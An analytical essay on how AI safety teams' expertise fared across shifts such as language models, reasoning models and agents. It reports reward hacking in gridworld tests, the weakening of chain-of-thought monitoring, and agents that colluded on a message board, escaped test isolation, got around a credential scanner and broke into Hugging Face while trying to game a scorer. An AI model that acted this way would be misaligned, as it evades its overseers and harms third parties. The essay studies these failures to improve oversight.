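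Some people disagreed with the leaders' reasoning. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, argued in a note to the strategy update that research remained MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that its theoretical experience could support work on safety standards. A commenter on the update thought that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop original approaches to the problem, and that many of them shared basic assumptions. The commenter compared them to the nineteenth-century physicists who spent decades looking for the ether. On this view, MIRI's long experience may have led it to mistake the failure of its own approach for evidence that the whole problem was hopeless.

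### Training from human preferences

Other alignment researchers worked with neural networks from the start. In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues, mainly from Google, OpenAI and two universities, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They preferred to avoid speculation about superintelligent machines, and set out five problems that researchers could study on the machine-learning systems of the time. One was how to train a system when checking its behaviour is too expensive to do often.

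In 2017 Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and others published a method that addressed part of this problem. People compared two short clips of an AI agent's behaviour and chose the better one. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained to get high scores from that network. People therefore had to judge only a small part of what the agent did.

The method carried over to language models with fairly modest changes. People compared pieces of text instead of clips, and the agent was a language model. The arrival of language models was competence-enhancing for the researchers who had developed the method, because they could still use what they knew about collecting judgements and training a network to predict them.

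Whether this group leads the field depends on what counts as success. Developers use its method widely, but MIRI thinks most alignment research either misses the central difficulties of controlling smarter-than-human systems or assumes them away. It would not accept wide use on current models as evidence that the method will work on smarter ones. The comparison therefore shows which knowledge stayed useful for training the systems developers actually built, but not who was right about alignment.

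### Reward hacking, a concept that survived

A system trained to get a high score may get one without doing what its designers wanted. Amodei and colleagues called this reward hacking and described it as a generalization of an older problem, "wireheading", in which a system tampers with its own reward signal. Their example was a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess. It might switch off its vision, or cover the mess with something it can't see through.

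In 2017 Leike and colleagues turned reward hacking and several other problems into small games on a grid, the AI Safety Gridworlds. In the games about badly specified goals, the agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden score records how well it did what the designers intended. Researchers originally used the games to study agents that learned from scratch. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the games to text and gave them to four language models.

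In one game, a shortcut runs through an area the agent should avoid. All four models preferred the shortcut whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, averaged a visible reward of 28.09 and a hidden score of 13.39, out of about 40 possible on each. In a tomato-watering game, it averaged a visible reward of 13.26 and a hidden score of 3.41.

The prompts did not tell the models the game's purpose or what to avoid, so some of these results may reflect ignorance. Çağatan and Zhao tested this in a boat race where the goal is to complete laps. Telling one version of Qwen3 to complete laps raised its average hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that missing instructions were not the main cause, because a Qwen3 model that reasons at length before acting scored 48.42 without the instruction. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the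 two models.

GPT-5-mini's behaviour in the boat race is also a doubtful example of reward hacking. It ended up moving back and forth between two squares to collect the same reward repeatedly, but its visible reward averaged only 9.43, compared with 24.07 for the model that completed laps. Because this strategy earned less visible reward than honest play, it looks at least partly like incompetence.

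Çağatan and Zhao found stronger evidence when they trained smaller models directly on the visible reward. The reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They argue that a language model is already competent enough to find a rewarding routine quickly, and settles on it before discovering the safe one. Several standard remedies, such as prompts that encourage exploration, did not solve the problem.

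The concept of reward hacking, and even the old games, still worked on a new kind of system. *Concrete Problems* had defined reward hacking in terms of a goal and a system that pursues it, without referring to how the system works inside. That abstraction can't fully explain why the concept remained useful, because MIRI's mathematics was at least as abstract. Researchers could also measure reward hacking in any system that learns from a reward. Developers have since made such training a standard step for language models, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats reward hacking, once a "theoretical curiosity", as a systemic risk.

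An experienced researcher would have known to look for reward hacking in language models, which is an advantage over a newcomer who had never heard of it. But they would not have known from experience how to fix it. A researcher used to agents that start out acting almost at random might also have expected a more competent starting point to help, but it seems to have made the safe behaviour harder to find.

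### Whether experience explains who led

The people who led after the shift had experience, but often not the kind their field valued. Bowman says that GPT-3 did not really come from the language-processing community, which saw the people behind much of the early work on scaling as outsiders. They knew how to train large networks, so they brought relevant experience from outside, as the Navarros did in cement. In alignment, Christiano and his co-authors had trained networks before language models became dominant. A lack of experience does not seem to be what helped in either field.

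This argument can easily become circular, with the right experience defined as whatever the winners had. In 2016 nobody could be sure that neural networks would lead to the most capable systems. MIRI had its own machine learning agenda that year and could have invested more heavily in it. Like IBM with the RISC processor, it had access to the relevant ideas but committed to something else. MIRI did so because it believed neural networks would be too opaque to make safe, not out of habit.

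Money explains little about MIRI's change of course. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and it spent the most in 2020, the year it gave up its main programme. MIRI (2024) expected to end 2024 with reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years. It could not have afforded to build the largest models with these sums, but it wasn't trying to.

Computing power mattered more in language processing. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, which has more resources than most academic laboratories, says that ChatGPT revealed a huge gap between OpenAI and everyone else. The institute then built its own model, OLMo, and released it in 2024 with full public access. An established group could take part once it had the resources, but it did not lead. Computing power was necessary, but it didn't determine which of the companies that had it would move first.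 Google had plenty, and had invented the transformer and released BERT, but OpenAI still got to GPT-3 first. Emily Bender of the University of Washington recalls hearing from Timnit Gebru, then an AI ethics researcher at Google, that colleagues there kept pushing to build something bigger than OpenAI's model.

Alignment researchers did not need large models to invent training from human preferences, which they first tested on video games and simulated robots. Access to large models became more important later, as a complementary asset, when the best systems to study belonged to a few developers. Working for a developer did not guarantee enough access. Jan Leike, one of the method's inventors, later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to solve alignment within four years. He said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, and OpenAI disbanded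 it after he and his co-leader left in 2024.

Incumbents are hard to separate from newcomers mainly because people move between organizations. Bowman went from New York University to Anthropic. Julian Michael, who was a doctoral student in language processing when BERT appeared, became head of a safety and alignment laboratory at Scale AI. MIRI sent researchers and engineers who didn't fit its narrow requirements to Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, and helped set up an office that Redwood used. A safety team at a new company could start with people who had spent years designing tests for language systems. If that team outperformed an older group, the result would be little evidence about the value of inexperience.

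## Reading a model's reasoning: a method that depends on one design choice

Researchers trained older systems from human preferences before they applied the method to language models. Language models also gave safety teams something new to inspect, the chain of thought. This is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A model repairing a program might write that a test keeps failing, weigh two possible causes and decide which file to change. A safety team can read this reasoning as well as the repaired program.

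Early language models wrote out their reasoning only when asked. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do it at length through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several safety organizations explain why the resulting text is useful for safety and why it may not stay useful.

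Their main argument rests on how a transformer works. A transformer passes each token, a word or part of a word, up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it down as a token and then reads it. A long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Developers mostly reward the final answer, so the reasoning is under less pressure to look good. Models that cheat on a task have often openly written that they were cheating, with phrases such as "Let's hack".

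A model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, and some harmful actions may need very little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads the written reasoning and flags anything suspicious, as one layer of protection among several.

Other researchers soon built on the method. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring a chain of thought on whether a reader can follow it and whether it contains all the reasoning behind the answer. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers how the method could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to train or release. It concludes that the most advanced systems would have to keep reasoning in readable text, or someone would have to train another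 model to translate their reasoning into text. Both the measurements and the safety case therefore depend on a design in which models write out long reasoning in words.

### How far the written reasoning has weakened

Evidence from early 2026 was encouraging. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study by OpenAI and three universities that gave models instructions about their chains of thought, such as avoiding a certain word. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the instruction in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning ran to 10,000 characters. OpenAI considered this a good sign because a model that can't control its reasoning presumably can't disguise it. The study also found that a common form of reinforcement learning made models much less able to control their reasoning.

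OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six months later. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases when its reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The 0.3% figure isn't directly comparable, because longer reasoning is harder to control. But Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the earlier finding. A safety team that had learned in March to expect more of this training to make reasoning more trustworthy would have been wrong by September.

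OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card attributes most of the decline to shorter and less informative chains of thought, some of them nearly empty. When Astra reasoned at more length, most of the gap closed, though it remained in some tests. Astra could also do far more without writing any reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute suggested that the tasks Astra could complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by the time a person would need.

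OpenAI stresses that its most worrying findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. In its other evaluations, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could conceal reasoning that a task required, so reading the model's reasoning probably still works on problems too hard to solve without writing it out. But the shorter chains of thought also appeared in ordinary tests, so the instructions to avoid detection can't explain them.

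OpenAI later looked for the causes. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and colleagues report that models reason better without writing if they are better at predicting text to begin with, or if their architecture is changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent, although they call both their measures imperfect proxies. Inc. Russia's account of the study adds that in some tests, models with more control were no better at avoiding detection.

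Developers can also save money by having models write out less reasoning. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model that reasoned at length sometimes matched a stronger one that wrote little. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power. A developer can therefore keep some of the readability by paying for more computing power.

### Reasoning in numbers instead of words

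A language model represents information as long lists of numbers called activations. Every language model does some of its reasoning in these activations, and researchers have been designing models that can do much more of it there. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) explains one such design, the looped transformer, which sends the activations through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. Each pass can add a step of reasoning, and the result can return to an earlier layer without becoming text. This removes the restriction on which Korbak and colleagues based their argument.

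Kahn reports that in some studies looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. That makes them serious competitors on efficiency, but it doesn't show that a model could solve its hardest problems without writing out its reasoning. Astra, which uses looping in part of its network, still produces a chain of thought.

It is unclear how much looping contributed to Astra's decline. Pachocki said OpenAI had limited looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. The system card is "quite confident" that architecture does not specifically account for the model's greater control over its reasoning. That statement doesn't cover Astra's ability to do more without writing, which the November study found some architectural changes improve. The system card also found that the two abilities rose together.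 Looping could therefore have made Astra harder to monitor by reducing its need to write, even if it had no direct effect on control.

Several experts Kahn interviewed worried more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, pointed out that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. He asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard with technical specifications for how readable a model's reasoning must be.

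### What else depends on the text

The same change can affect two groups' skills very differently, as the jet airliner did for aircraft makers and airlines. To the engineers who build a model, a looped block looks like a modular innovation, because it replaces one part of the network and the model still takes in and produces text. But a safety team uses the chain of thought in several parts of its work, and a change in it affects how those parts fit together.

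For example, a model that recognizes an evaluation may behave better than it would in real use, so testers search its reasoning for signs of recognition. OpenAI found such signs in 9.6% of Astra's runs on a set of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a later model wrote out less of its reasoning and the figure fell, testers couldn't tell whether it recognized fewer tests or just mentioned them less often. They would know less about how far to trust the rest of the evaluation.

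The reasoning text also connects training to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes checks during training and before deployment on how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases. According to the system card, OpenAI will not accept a decline in monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. If the reasoning became unreadable, the team would have to replace the monitor and also work out what its own evaluations mean and what evidence should permit a release.

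In Henderson and Clark's terms, the change is closer to architectural for the safety team than for the model's designers. It would be radical if the team also had to replace reading text with measuring activations. None of the AI researchers cited here uses these categories, so the classification is an extrapolation.

A partial loss of readable reasoning is easier to misread than a complete loss, which would be obvious. Suppose two models each misbehave in 100 of 10,000 runs, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning catches 80 of the first model's bad runs. The second model writes almost no reasoning in half of its bad runs, so the monitor catches only 40. The safety team sees half as many alerts, just as it would if the second model misbehaved half as often.

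OpenAI faced a version of this problem. Across 54,218 simulated coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Weaker monitoring could explain some of that difference, but probably not most of it, because OpenAI's production monitor also covers the model's actions, and many severe kinds of misbehaviour are recognizable from actions alone. Subtler kinds are harder to identify this way. If a model does poorly at a research task, for instance, its actions may not show whether it failed on purpose. Six days after release, OpenAI revised the system card to say that readers should interpret the alignment results with the limits of monitoring in mind.

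Established teams had been warned about the general problem. Korbak and colleagues listed new architectures among the threats to readable reasoning in July 2025, more than a year before Astra, and many of these researchers worked for the companies that would be affected. But a team that knows its method may fail can still misread a particular set of results.

### Which experience loses value and which gains

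Skills specific to the text itself are the most vulnerable. If a model stopped writing out its reasoning, a team would have little use for what it had learned about which phrases precede a reward hack, or from adjusting a monitor to that model's way of writing. The measures of legibility and coverage could not be used either.

Designing tests would remain useful, and some tests would become more important. The 2025 roadmap already called for tests of which dangerous things a model can do without a chain of thought. Experience monitoring actions should also remain useful. In OpenAI's ordinary tests, a monitor given only the model's actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, although some of that improvement came from flaws in the tests.

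On 18 August, about two weeks before it reported Astra's decline, OpenAI announced that it was expanding chain-of-thought monitoring. The method still worked on many tasks, and OpenAI had just had a serious security incident. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the incident. The expansion resembles the way threatened firms kept investing in their old products, but these reasons explain it more simply.

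OpenAI has also added a method that doesn't depend on text. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring now uses probes, small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's activations. Other models then review the reasoning and the actions.

OpenAI has lost some of its experience with the older method. Around the start of October 2026, it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all co-wrote the 2025 paper. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that they had raised concerns about whether the reasoning of OpenAI's models would stay legible. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three dispute this account. A newcomer could now hire them,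 which would shorten its break-even delay.

### Reading the activations

Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal state directly, are best placed to gain. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes the Jacobian lens, a method Anthropic developed to find concepts a model could put into words but hasn't.

The method measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the model's final layer, at that point in the text and later. The researchers average this effect over a thousand prompts, so that it reflects the model's general tendencies and not one particular context. The average is a matrix, J, which they apply to the activations h that they want to read:

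word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. The other two operations adjust the scale and convert the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later.

In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared on the list although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the pattern affected the reasoning. When they removed the most active of these patterns throughout, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step problems fell almost to zero.

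Gurnee and colleagues then tried the lens on models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. As it began to answer 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked highly, while almost no such words did for an unmodified model. Another model had a hidden aim of exploiting biases in the system that scored its answers. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words for this model but never for a normal one. An older version of the lens found neither word.

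These results are promising, but the researchers knew what the models had learned and could choose which words to count. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to notice a few revealing words among many ordinary ones. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues describe it as approximate and incomplete.

Interpretability also depends on a model's design. The lens translates activations into the model's vocabulary, so it needs a model that produces words. Gurnee and colleagues studied models that run through their layers once for each token, whereas a looped transformer runs some layers repeatedly. A team would have to check whether one average still described every pass. Its experience should make that check easier, but the lens might still need changes.

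### A team that gave up on its own tool

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already faced the question of when to stop relying on a favourite tool. It had spent years working on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept people could understand. In 2024 the team released a large public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models.

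In March 2025 the team published a test of how well sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt that the detectors had not seen in training. Detectors built on the autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. Retraining the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to do less basic research on sparse autoencoders, but kept them as one tool among others.

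DeepMind's researchers compared sparse autoencoders with probes, which take less compute, on a task with known answers. Their experience didn't stop them from changing course after seeing the result, and most of what they knew about activations still applied. However, the test covered only one use of sparse autoencoders. They were meant to reveal features nobody had thought to look for, which a probe can't do because it needs examples of what it should find.

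The tool is still in use. Google DeepMind released a new collection for its Gemma 3 models in December 2025, and Gurnee and colleagues still use the idea that only a few features are strongly active at once. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, independently replicated some of their findings on a model with public weights.

Outside groups with this kind of experience are starting to get the access they lacked. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models at OpenAI during training runs. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will send a team of six for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of groups but objects that they will have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive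 had promised. One of the four claims Apollo will assess is that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards would be detectable.

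## Agents on live networks: familiar parts in a new arrangement

Safety teams developed many of their methods on models that gave one answer at a time. Developers now also run models in large numbers as agents, which use tools such as a browser or a command line and may work on a task for hours or days. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test that should have been isolated. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators both published long reports on the incident, which provide evidence on whether the move to agents was an architectural innovation for safety teams.

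A test of an AI model has five main parts:

- the model itself;
- the test environment, meaning the computers and software the model can use;
- the scorer, a program that decides whether the model completed the task;
- the network boundary, which limits what the test environment can connect to;
- the monitor, which watches for dangerous behaviour.

Tests of single answers have most of these parts too, though the network boundary and the monitor do little in them. Agents changed several of the links between the parts without requiring a new idea behind any of them.

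| Link | With single answers | With many long-running agents |
|---|---|---|
| Between copies of the model | Copies can't affect one another | Copies can communicate through anything they share |
| Between the model and the scorer | The model answers and the scorer marks the answer | Agents can study the scorer and try to tamper with it |
| Between the task and the network boundary | An impossible task distorts a score | An impossible task gives agents a reason to look for a way out |
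| Between the model's actions and the monitor | The monitor can judge each output separately | Acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result |

This table applies Henderson and Clark's ideas to the incident. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators use those terms.

### How isolated agents came to work together

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI says in its technical report of 26 August that it ran the test without its products' safeguards to find out the most the models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package service. Many of the test environments used the same login for this service.

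The trouble began in May, during training, when an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. They used the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI's responders discovered the takeover the next day, shut the service down, and rebuilt it without the shared login and the flaws they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

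The agents then found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to take control of some of its servers and copy private code. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborative and had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

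OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. Their written reasoning shows they recognized the attack as outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they tended to help their peers.

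The two reports differ on the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out the answers the scorer expected. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. They hoped data on Hugging Face would help them get past this check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

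The investigators' account explains why agents that already had the answers kept searching. It draws on the messages and the reasoning recorded in about 1,300 agent runs. But the investigators had only six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test, so both describe a form of reward hacking.

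### Which links failed

According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The test's creators acknowledge that some tasks may be impossible. When a test asks for single answers, an impossible question only slightly lowers every model's score. But these agents rarely gave up, so impossible tasks gave them a reason to probe the environment. A tester could know that some tasks were impossible without recognizing the risk to containment.

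Communication also changed what the agents could do. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that similar agents working alone probably could not have reached, even with much more time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their chance of passing, so that others could learn from the results. Testing one agent alone would have revealed little about this.

A gap in the training environment also seems to have weakened the test environment. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that agents had sometimes earned rewards by probing their surroundings for unintended tools. This behaviour became more common over part of one training run. The research model had also been in training while the first message board was open, and when it was later tested on ExploitGym, it found a new way to set up another.

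Safety teams often test a model shortly before release, which makes sense when the public is the first group the model could harm. That timing failed here because the research model was never going to be released, and it did its damage while OpenAI was testing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

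The main objection to calling the change architectural is that one of the parts, the model, had changed a great deal. In a separate incident, one of OpenAI's long-running models spent an hour finding a way out of its test environment so that it could post a result online. Earlier models had given up on that step. During the July incident, a single agent got past the network access controls before it had any help from a large group. A more capable and persistent model might have escaped even if it had been running alone.

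Henderson and Clark say that an architectural innovation often starts with a change to one part. The stronger model can explain how agents got out, but the new links between agents better explain why hundreds of them then worked on the same attack. For the safety team, the change was partly architectural, but it also involved a large improvement in the model.

### When OpenAI noticed and what it concluded

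The delays depend heavily on which event one measures from. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's report, but the disclosure date for the message board comes from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Event | Date of event | Internal discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents begin leaving one another messages | 12 May | About 26 May | 5 August |
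| Agents take control of the package service | 26 June | 5 July | 26 August at the latest |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |

OpenAI disclosed the break-in a day after it found evidence that its agents were involved, but eight weeks after an internal team first saw agents exchanging messages. Hugging Face had cut the agents off by 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, before either company knew who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

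Anthropic's three-month delay occurred because nobody there had searched the test records, whereas people at OpenAI saw several of the signs as they appeared but did not put them together.

The alert of 27 June is OpenAI's closest equivalent to the complaints that Kasper misread. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and correctly identified the new link: agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons, so we can't say that they misread the signal as Kasper did. They may have thought the behaviour was harmless, or assumed the network boundary would hold.

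The response on 5 and 6 July resembles Kasper's mistake in that OpenAI repaired the package service while the agents' habit of working together remained. But Kasper held on to an explanation it was sure of. OpenAI's leaders either did not know about the message board or did not grasp its importance, although the 27 June responders had described it more than a week earlier. This is closer to the problem at GCA, where few people were responsible for how the parts interacted.

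OpenAI's own diagnosis supports this. The company writes that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety incident or security incident, and that recognizing it can require several specialist teams. Alignment researchers had known about reward hacking for a decade, and security engineers knew how intruders spread through a network. To understand the incident, someone had to see that agents trying to cheat on a test could behave like intruders. The outside investigators can't confirm this diagnosis, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's handling of the incident.

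Another group at OpenAI had already learned part of the lesson. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems with a model that staff used internally for long tasks. In one case, when a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, the model got around the scanner through a series of steps and openly wrote that it was doing so. OpenAI concluded that a monitor must consider where a whole sequence of actions leads, because each step can look acceptable by itself. It paused access to the model, built a monitor that follows the whole sequence, and then restored limited access.

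OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and by then the improved safeguards had been in use for several weeks. But the company had focused its monitoring on staff who used models for coding, and had paid less attention to training runs and tests. So the group responsible for internal use had recognized that agents needed a different kind of oversight, while ExploitGym was still running with older safeguards. Each team in a company has its own recognition delay, and a lesson one team has learned may take weeks or months to reach the next.

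### Misconfiguration, weak security and haste

Misconfiguration explains Anthropic's incidents well, since staff believed an environment was closed when it had internet access. It explains less of what happened at OpenAI, where agents had access to the package service by design because many of them needed to install software. Agents escaped through flaws in the service that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer had known about.

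Weak security practice is a stronger explanation. OpenAI gave the same login to many test environments that it meant to keep separate, and a security engineer could have objected to that without knowing anything about AI. On 19 July, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's machines through a publicly known flaw in its operating system. OpenAI stresses that traditional principles, such as giving each system only the access it needs, remain vital. On this view, OpenAI failed to apply old knowledge, and the incident is little evidence that such knowledge had become outdated.

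But how much security is enough depends on the threats a team expects. OpenAI writes that its controls balanced security and usefulness based on how it understood the threat at the time. A shared login to a package service is a small risk if each agent works alone and gives up easily, but a serious one if thousands of persistent agents can use the service to communicate. So part of what looks like carelessness may have been an outdated belief about how the parts of the test fit together.

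The failed repair supports this. Within two days of the rebuild, agents had found another way out and another way to exchange messages. Better login practices would have closed only one route. But tighter isolation of the whole package service might have prevented the attack, and security engineers have long known how to isolate systems.

Haste could have contributed too. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general says the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and accuses the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A court has yet to test these allegations. The decisions to resume cybersecurity tests two days after discovering the takeover and to let the run continue on 27 June would fit them, but would also fit a sincere belief that the problem was under control.

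Internal records from the time could help decide between haste and misreading. People in a hurry might have noted the danger and carried on, whereas people relying on outdated assumptions would have seen little danger. OpenAI's report describes what staff did but very little of what they thought. Haste also makes misreading more likely, since a team under pressure has less time to question its assumptions.

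### Whether newcomers do better

If experience with older tests was the handicap, newcomers should have handled agents better. The record doesn't clearly show whether they did, because the outside groups involved had experience of their own.

Irregular, which specializes in security tests for AI models, supplied the misconfigured environment in Anthropic's incidents. Irregular made this mistake despite being outside the developer. Dividing the work between two organizations created a new link that failed, their shared understanding of how the environment was set up. The case is weak evidence about newcomers, though, because a specialist firm also has habits.

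METR is also experienced. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had already assessed developers' internal models and drawn on an exercise in which testers worked inside a company. METR's investigators were new to OpenAI's systems, though, and had no part in designing the test. They produced a detailed account of the agents' motives in six days.

The investigators also made mistakes. They saw the name "PHASEONE" often in the agents' messages and at first took it for a stage in one of the group's projects. On their third visit they learned that it was an agent that had coordinated hundreds of assignments. They also revised their report substantially after each visit, as OpenAI gave them fuller data. Unlike Kasper, they noticed that their evidence was incomplete and asked for more, but they could get it only because OpenAI was willing to invite them back.

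Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, later said there were no good approaches for understanding and overseeing what many AI agents are doing together. If he is right, everyone still has to learn the most important part of the new task, so incumbents have little lead in that part, whatever they know about the rest, and newcomers have none.

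Hugging Face, which was not testing the agents, cut them off about two days after they broke in. Its staff could treat the activity as an ordinary intrusion and didn't need to understand reward hacking or ExploitGym. OpenAI's responders had a harder problem, because some strange behaviour is expected in a test that asks agents to attack software. A security team's experience can therefore remain useful at the target of an attack but be harder to apply at its source.

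Outsiders have also found faults that insiders missed. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a separate review that began in July. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its products, but the reviewers have not verified this. The review supports using outside experts with good access. It doesn't show that inexperience helps, since the reviewers knew a great deal about how monitoring can fail.

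### What OpenAI changed

The monitor that follows whole sequences of actions existed before the Hugging Face attack became known, and OpenAI has published a small test of it. The company reran cases in which its long-running model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity.

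The result is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI gives no numbers and chose cases it already knew about. The model also didn't necessarily repeat the same misbehaviour in the rerun. Some of the misses seem more serious than the label suggests. In one, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that could have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

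After the attack, OpenAI also extended chain-of-thought monitoring to training and testing. It claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but staff had received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the run continue, so another alert might not have prevented it unless someone acted on it.

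A new rule about responding to alerts may matter more. If the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff no longer have to be convinced of the danger before they stop a run. Under this rule, the alert of 27 June should probably have led to a pause if the system had classed it as serious.

The rule will be hard to keep if false alarms are frequent. OpenAI made the first version of its sequence monitor deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often. Such adjustments are necessary, but they also create an information filter as staff learn which alerts they can safely ignore. What they learn may be wrong for the next kind of agent.

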